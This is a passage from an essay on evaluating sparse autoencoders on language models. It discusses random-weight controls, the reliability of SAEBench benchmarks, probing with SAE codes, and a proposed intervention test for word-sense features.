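This has a cosine of 0.6 with u, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature. They are right, but a direction with a cosine of 0.6 can still carry a lot of information about the feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a cosine of at most about 0.31 with u. Under that limit, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, which is still fairly high.

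The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAE's score of 0.720 is about 0.22 above that level, while the frozen decoder's 0.554 is only about 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which suggests that none of the edits had much effect.

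Other results also favour full training. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds and made 30 comparisons on each measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of identifying a concept from one feature, and in 20 of causal editing. Training helps, but an SAE can still score fairly well on these tests with half of its parts fixed at random.

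Interpretability is the most relevant measure for the fourth premise. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote a description, and a second copy used the description to predict which other passages would activate the feature. The score of 0.87 came from the model with a soft-frozen decoder, whose encoder could learn freely. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so only a minority of random detectors respond to something easy to describe.

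Korznikov and colleagues also ran a harder version of their test on artificial activations, in which some of the 3,200 known features were far more common than others. The most common were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about 3 in a million. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common. If the same happens with language, an SAE could learn a feature for a word's main sense and miss its rarer senses, even if it reconstructs activations accurately.

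### Features of untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used fully trained SAEs but replaced the learned weights of the language models with random ones. They did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models contain nothing learned from text about what words mean.

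They then trained SAEs on these models and had a language model describe 100 features from each. To score a description, they used another prompt to show passages with certain tokens marked and ask whether the marks fitted the description. For the largest model they tested, features from the trained and random versions got similar scores. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

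The control suggests an explanation. Even a random transformer normally starts every use of "space" from the same vector, so an SAE can easily learn a feature for the word. The description "the word 'space'" would be accurate and score well, even though the feature contains no information about the word's sense. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature represents meaning.

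Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

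A language model with random weights would be a useful control for the original distance experiment too. Even in an untrained transformer, context changes the activation for "space", and an SAE could increase the distance between activations from different contexts. If the increase were as large as in the trained GPT-2, we could infer little from it about what GPT-2 has learned of the word's senses.

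### The reliability of the benchmarks

Many of these comparisons use SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks whether SAEBench scores are repeatable, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the ground truth on artificial data.

To check repeatability, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. In the standard test, which identifies a concept from one feature, the scores of two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 to show a real difference. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is slightly smaller than that, so a single run of each SAE could not have established it, though the threshold comes from a different SAE and is only a rough guide to Korznikov and colleagues' results.

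Two tests failed more seriously. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features linked to one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. Spurious Correlation Removal removes the features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier meant to identify professions. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. With the usual setting of 10 features, a perfect dictionary for the artificial data ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

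Tests that identify concepts from a few features did better. On the artificial data, their scores rose with the similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones, with rank correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9. But with 16 features per concept, the scores could no longer separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones, because nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check interpretability or RAVEL on the artificial data, because both need real language.

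SAEs with similar scores can also learn very different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs trained on little text scored well. But for one type of SAE, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, had a close match in the version trained on 500 million.

Researchers could run the same checks on Polysemous Distinction by measuring how the distance changes during training, how much it varies between random seeds, and whether it rises as more known features are recovered in artificial data. Since sparse random codes lie far apart, a large distance early in training would be a warning sign.

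### Probes on codes and activations

The most reliable test in Chanin's audit uses 113 datasets and is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect concepts from either activations or SAE codes. The codes contain no information about a concept beyond what is in the activations, but if one feature already represents the concept, a probe might need fewer examples to learn to detect it.

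Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose conditions in which this should help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, probes on SAE codes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, when labels were wrong and when the test data differed. Simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results in finding misleading correlations and faulty datasets, tasks for which SAEs had at first seemed useful.

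These findings are evidence against using SAEs to build accurate classifiers. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to understand a model, because a probe with a weight for every entry of an activation may be accurate but hard to interpret. Someone who wants to know what the model represents might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to use a probe based on one well-described feature. This holds only if the description is correct, and a large cosine distance between codes doesn't show whether it is.

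### Intervening on a sense feature

Changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour can show whether the model uses that feature. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that it explains the model's computation. They point out that a feature can have a good description even if the model doesn't use it, and that the strongest claims require this kind of intervention.

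Suppose an SAE has one feature for "space" as the region beyond the Earth and another for "space" as a gap. Researchers could take a sentence about astronauts, remove the first feature from the activation at "space", and add the second:

a′ = a − f_outer d_outer + s d_gap

Here a is the original activation, f_outer is the first feature's strength, d_outer and d_gap are the two decoder directions, and s is a typical strength for the second feature. Changing the activation directly, instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, avoids adding the reconstruction error. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

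If the features represent the senses and the model uses them, continuations about rockets should become less likely and continuations about gaps more likely. The model should still treat "space" as a singular noun, and its predictions about unrelated parts of the sentence should hardly change. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated sense-selective neurons, and Fereidouni and colleagues removed concepts from SAE codes, which are both steps towards such a test.

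The distance between activations or codes can't show whether a model uses the difference between the sense features, because it is calculated without running the later layers. Two models could be identical up to layer 4, with later layers that use this difference in only one of them. Their activations, codes and distances at layer 4 would be the same, but intervening on the sense features would change the output of only that model.

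The intervention also needs controls. One is a change of the same size in a random direction, which would show how easily any disturbance alters the output. Another is the difference in means, which is the average activation for one sense minus the average for the other. It requires labelled sentences but no SAE. Chanin reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that both this method and ordinary prompting steered models better than SAE features did.

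Researchers should also choose the two features before seeing the effects of changing them. In the RAVEL test, training selects which feature strengths to transfer, so it can find a useful combination among tens of thousands of features even if no single feature represents the target fact. Changing two features chosen in advance is a stricter test of whether each sense has its own feature.

An edit might succeed only because the direction d_gap directly raises the probability of words such as "between", whatever word's activation it is added to. Adding it to the activation for an unrelated noun would help to rule this out. If the edit has no effect, the model may still represent the sense in other features, especially if feature splitting or absorption has spread it across several of them.
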